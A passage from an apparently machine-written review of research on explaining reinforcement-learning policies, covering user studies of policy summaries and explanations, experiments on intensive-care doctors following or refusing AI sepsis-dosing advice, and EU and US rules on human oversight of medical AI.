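Researchers judge an explanation by how much people say they trust or understand the policy, how well people predict its behaviour, or whether people follow its good advice and reject its bad advice. Ratings of trust and understanding are the easiest to collect, and Cheng and colleagues describe user surveys as a common starting point. Many researchers don't test their explanations on people. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study.

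Ratings don't test understanding, because people can feel that they understand a policy and be wrong. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants gave high ratings to statements such as "I feel I can anticipate the agents' next moves", but they weren't asked to predict any moves, which would have tested whether they could. Qian and colleagues likewise measured trust by showing people clips of an agent and its surrogate and asking them to rate each. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reports that interactive explanations raised trust, but acknowledges that self-reports limit this conclusion.

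Higher trust can even do harm. Suppose that 90 of a policy's 100 recommendations are good and 10 are bad, and that an explanation makes all of them more persuasive:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice that doctors follow | 80% (72 cases) | 90% (81 cases) |
| Bad advice that doctors follow | 20% (2 cases) | 50% (5 cases) |
| Difference between the two rates | 60 points | 40 points |

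The doctors' trust and agreement both rise, but they become worse at telling good advice from bad. They follow nine more good recommendations and three more bad ones. Patients are worse off if following a bad recommendation does more than three times as much harm as following a good one does good.

Watching what people do is better than asking them, but researchers need to count the cases where an AI is right separately from the cases where it is wrong. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) had participants choose whether to estimate a house price themselves or let an AI do it, with a possible gift as an incentive to choose carefully. Some saw counterfactual explanations, which describe how the estimate would change if the inputs were different. Only explanations that used ranges of values significantly improved both understanding and "demonstrated trust", meaning how often participants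 chose the AI, compared with a control group. Choosing the AI more often is a good sign only if its estimates are usually better than the participants' own.

### Showing people a few chosen moments

Nobody can watch an agent in every situation, so a policy summary shows people a small selection. The best-known method comes from Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, who select states by their importance:

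I(s) = max_a Q(s,a) − min_a Q(s,a)

A state is therefore important if, by the agent's estimates, the best and worst actions lead to very different results. If three actions have estimates of 90, 85 and 10, the importance is 80. If the estimates are 50, 49 and 48, the importance is 2, and viewers would learn little from seeing which action the agent picks. VIPER uses almost the same quantity to decide in which states its decision tree must copy the agent's choice correctly.

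Amir and Amir applied the rule to agents that play Ms. Pac-Man. The software ran 50 games, kept the five most important moments, and showed each in a clip of 40 consecutive states. Forty participants watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf, earning ten cents each time they picked the better player. Their odds of choosing correctly were about 12 times as high with these summaries as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were particularly misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early in the game.

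Important states can resemble one another, so Amir and Amir also tested a version that avoids near-duplicates by letting a new state replace only the most similar one already in the summary. In an experiment with 48 people, this version helped them tell apart the two agents whose skill was closest. A summary can still mislead if two agents behave alike in the important states and differently elsewhere. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that agents of very different ability can then have similar summaries, and proposes showing people where the agents disagree.

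The importance rule has several weaknesses for a sepsis policy. The worst of 25 treatments may be one that nobody would consider, such as the maximum of both drugs for a mildly ill patient, so almost every state could look important. Amir and Amir acknowledge this problem for agents with many possible actions. Q estimates are also unreliable for treatments that clinicians rarely give, so a large gap may come from an estimation error. Because the rule uses the agent's own estimates, the summary would leave out the sickest patients if those estimates wrongly rated all treatments as equally good for them.

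The method also needs states that people can read. A Pac-Man player who sees a ghost closing in understands the danger at once, but five average sepsis stays contain 5 × 13 × 47 = 3,055 measurements. Doctors are used to reading charts, so they might still learn something from five well-chosen patients. Without a simulator, though, the summary can't show what would have happened if the policy's own choices had been followed.

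A language model can instead summarise the agent's behaviour in prose. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had a model summarise an agent's strategy from written descriptions of what the agent saw and did in 50 episodes of a simple grid game. The agent had to find a key and unlock a door. Of 192 participants, 75.5% preferred this text to a HIGHLIGHTS video. But their accuracy in matching a summary to the right agent did not differ significantly between text and video for any of the three agents. For one agent, the text made participants significantly more confident in their answers.

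Some participants liked the text summary because it explained why the agent acted as it did. The language model that wrote it had no access to the agent's network, so any reasons it gave were guesses based on the agent's behaviour. Six experts who watched videos of the agents agreed with most of the model's statements, with an average score of 0.82 out of 1. However, every expert who judged the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls" rejected it. The claim sounds plausible, and a reader with only the summary would have had no reason to doubt it.

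### Which explanations help people predict?

Towers and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents to each pursue one of four goals: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life as fast as possible. They then showed 100 participants a game screen with an explanation and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

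| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct when "very confident" | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

Participants felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they did little better than guessing when they used it. They did worse with the saliency maps, and the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. The expected rewards helped mainly with the agent that was trying to lose a life, the only one with negative rewards.

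The test puts saliency maps and descriptions of the next action at a disadvantage, since both explain a single move and one move may fit several goals. Even so, participants were often confident when they should have been unsure. The only explanation that worked consistently was a video, which is close to watching the agent. This is discouraging for sepsis policies, which people need explained because they can't judge them by watching.

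People can answer questions about a policy more accurately when an explanation states the facts they need. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, studied teams of robots that divide up tasks such as rescuing victims and fighting fires. They summarised which robots did each task and which tasks had to come first. Twenty participants answered an average of 4.25 out of six questions correctly with these summaries, compared with 3.1 when they saw a separate chart for each robot. The participants rated the summaries as more complete but not significantly better in any other way, so people's ratings can fail to reflect a real improvement as well as suggest one that isn't there.

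In a second experiment with 21 people, Boggess and colleagues tested written answers to questions about when robots do a task, why they don't do it, and what they do next. The answers distinguished conditions that must hold from conditions that may matter. People made significantly more correct predictions with these answers than with the rival explanations, for all three kinds of question. The rival explanations were a somewhat weak baseline, because they described each robot separately and left out how the robots depended on one another. The experiment also relied on tasks with familiar names. An explanation built from unnamed features, like those in ReShap's Atari trees, couldn't help in the same way.

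People may need to see more than correct behaviour to learn a policy. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) adapted a technique from mathematics lessons in which pupils explain and correct a wrong answer. Thirty-nine participants learned how two simulated robots choose routes, such as whether a taxi drives through mud to save time. One group predicted routes, another also explained its predictions, and a third saw a wrong route, explained the error and corrected it. Everyone then predicted routes in new settings, and 30 people returned for another test 24 to 36 hours later.

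The experiment supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups didn't differ significantly in how many routes they predicted correctly, immediately or after the delay. The abstract nevertheless reports better retention, because the two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests while the third got slightly worse. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59). With 12 to 14 people in each group at the start, the experiment could have detected only a large effect, so the technique may still work. The difficulty of the policy mattered more than the teaching method. People did much better with the taxi than with a robot whose costs were more finely balanced.

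### Do explanations change doctors' doses?

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested explanations on the people who would use them. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe hourly doses of fluid and a vasopressor for 16 sepsis patients each, on a computer. For some patients the doctors saw only the case. For others they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, a dose from the AI Clinician, or that dose with a list of the inputs that had influenced it most. Compared with doctors who saw only the case, the average changes in dose were:

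| Extra information | Fluid (mL per hour) | Vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's advice changed prescriptions significantly, but the explanation had no visible extra effect. The doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who rated them higher didn't follow the explained advice more closely. Some said the listed inputs made little physiological sense.

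These results don't show whether the advice made treatment better or worse, since nobody knows the correct dose for each patient. Nagendran and colleagues also acknowledge that a ranking of inputs is a very simple explanation. A small study of insulin dosing suggests that a more elaborate system may not help much either. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians reviewed 40 patients without AI, with a recommended dose, and with a dose and an explanation. Accuracy improved slightly but not significantly, though a study with eight clinicians could have detected only a large improvement.

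### Refusing dangerous advice

To test whether doctors catch serious errors, Festor and colleagues deliberately included unsafe advice in their mock intensive-care ward, where a researcher played the nurse. Each of 38 intensive-care doctors treated six patients and received safe advice for four and unsafe advice for two. The unsafe advice was an extreme over- or underdose, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The researchers asked whether the doctors would stop the dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

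The doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but this includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the dose. A senior colleague probably would have stopped it, if one was available in time. When the nurse argued for the unsafe dose, two junior doctors who had refused it changed their minds.

The doctors could clearly tell safe advice from unsafe advice, but they would not be a reliable safeguard. Suppose a policy gives 1,000 recommendations, ten of them unsafe, and doctors behave as they did in the experiment. They would stop about eight unsafe doses and let two through, but they would also stop 287 safe ones, so almost all the advice they refused would be safe. Refusing safe advice may do little harm if the doctor's own dose is just as good, but it removes much of the benefit a better policy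 could offer. Doctors might also become less watchful if only one in 100 recommendations were unsafe, rather than one in three as in the experiment.

Doctors would probably find moderate errors harder to catch than the extreme ones in the experiment. Before getting any advice, 19 of these doctors chose fluid rates that differed from the group's average by a mean of 217 mL per hour, so a policy that was wrong by 150 mL per hour would be well within the range of ordinary disagreement.

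Festor and colleagues could not measure whether explanations helped, because no group of doctors saw the same advice without them. Every recommendation came with four explanations: how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives, the predicted effect on mortality, the five most important inputs, and the three most influential training examples. The researchers also invented both the doses and the explanations, so a doctor could not have used the explanations to find a fault in a real policy.

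Eye-tracking gives indirect evidence. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the 19 doctors whose gaze they could record. Doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 fixations compared with 704), and almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommended dose. Each explanation got about 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. This increase of a quarter was not statistically significant, but the researchers warn that the sample was too small to rule out a real effect. The doctors also didn't look back at the chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice. They may simply have compared the dose on the screen with the one they had just chosen.

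Evidence from other specialties gives little reason for optimism. Nagendran and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. In another experiment, on psychiatric drugs, explanations didn't protect doctors from deliberately poor recommendations.

A better experiment would randomly show or hide the explanation for both safe and unsafe advice. The explanation would help if it widened the gap between how often doctors follow safe advice and how often they follow unsafe advice. In the mock ward, that gap was 54 percentage points (71% versus 17%). Detecting a rise in refusals of unsafe doses from 83% to 92% would take about 420 unsafe cases, half with explanations and half without, and Festor and colleagues had 76 in total.

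### What the law expects of overseers

The European Union's AI Act relies on people to catch the mistakes of high-risk systems, which generally include AI in medical devices that need an independent safety assessment. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Neither article prescribes a particular kind of explanation.

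The Act as passed in 2024 applies these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving that date to August 2028. Under either date, the duties don't yet bind the maker of a sepsis system in December 2026.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One of several conditions is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. In 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended a plain-language description of the algorithm's logic, data and validation results. If software doesn't meet the conditions, the FDA can regulate it as a device and require evidence that it is safe and effective.

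The experiments support only part of what these rules assume. Doctors can override a system and usually do when a dose is extreme, but not always, and we don't know how they would respond to subtler errors. There is even less evidence that overseers can interpret a policy correctly. Towers and colleagues tested members of the public on a game, and their very confident participants were wrong most of the time with three of the four explanations. The American exemption seems particularly vulnerable. If doctors can see the basis for a recommendation but can't use it to find errors, the software may avoid device regulation without having an effective human check.

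### Can validation replace explanation?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that doctors can't use current explanations to judge whether to trust a decision about an individual patient. They share Rudin's objections to saliency maps and to explanations that may be wrong without the user knowing, and add that people tend to assume a network found what they would have looked for. They recommend thorough validation instead, as with drugs such as paracetamol, which doctors prescribed for decades without fully understanding how it works because there was good evidence that it worked. They still think explanations can help developers and auditors find faults in a model as a whole.

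The doctors in the 2023 dosing experiment seem to have similar priorities. They rated the importance of randomised trial evidence at 3.33 out of 5 and of observational evidence at 3.01, both well above their ratings of how useful the explanations were.

One reply is that validation measures average performance, while a doctor has to treat individual patients. A policy that improves survival overall could still be dangerous for a rare kind of patient whom the trial hardly included. Festor and colleagues describe a "mysterious oracle" whose advice is usually better than the doctor's but occasionally worse, with no indication of when. A reliable explanation of individual decisions would therefore be valuable, but this doesn't show that current methods provide one, so the main argument of Ghassemi and colleagues still stands.

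Rudin's argument for readable models is a stronger reply, because such a model is its own explanation. Doctors would still need evidence that its rules help patients, and they would have to notice when a rule was wrong for a particular patient. The experiments with sepsis doctors did not test this kind of explanation.

The comparison with drugs is also imperfect because a policy's inputs depend on local habits and equipment, whereas a tablet contains the same substance in every hospital. If a policy relies heavily on the previous dose, as Gross suspected of the one trained on ICU-Sepsis, a trial in one hospital may provide little evidence about how the policy would perform in another where doctors dose differently. Knowing about this reliance would help the second hospital decide what to check before using the policy. Its engineers and auditors could do these checks in advance, when they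 would have more time to run interventions on the policy than a doctor deciding on the next hour's dose.
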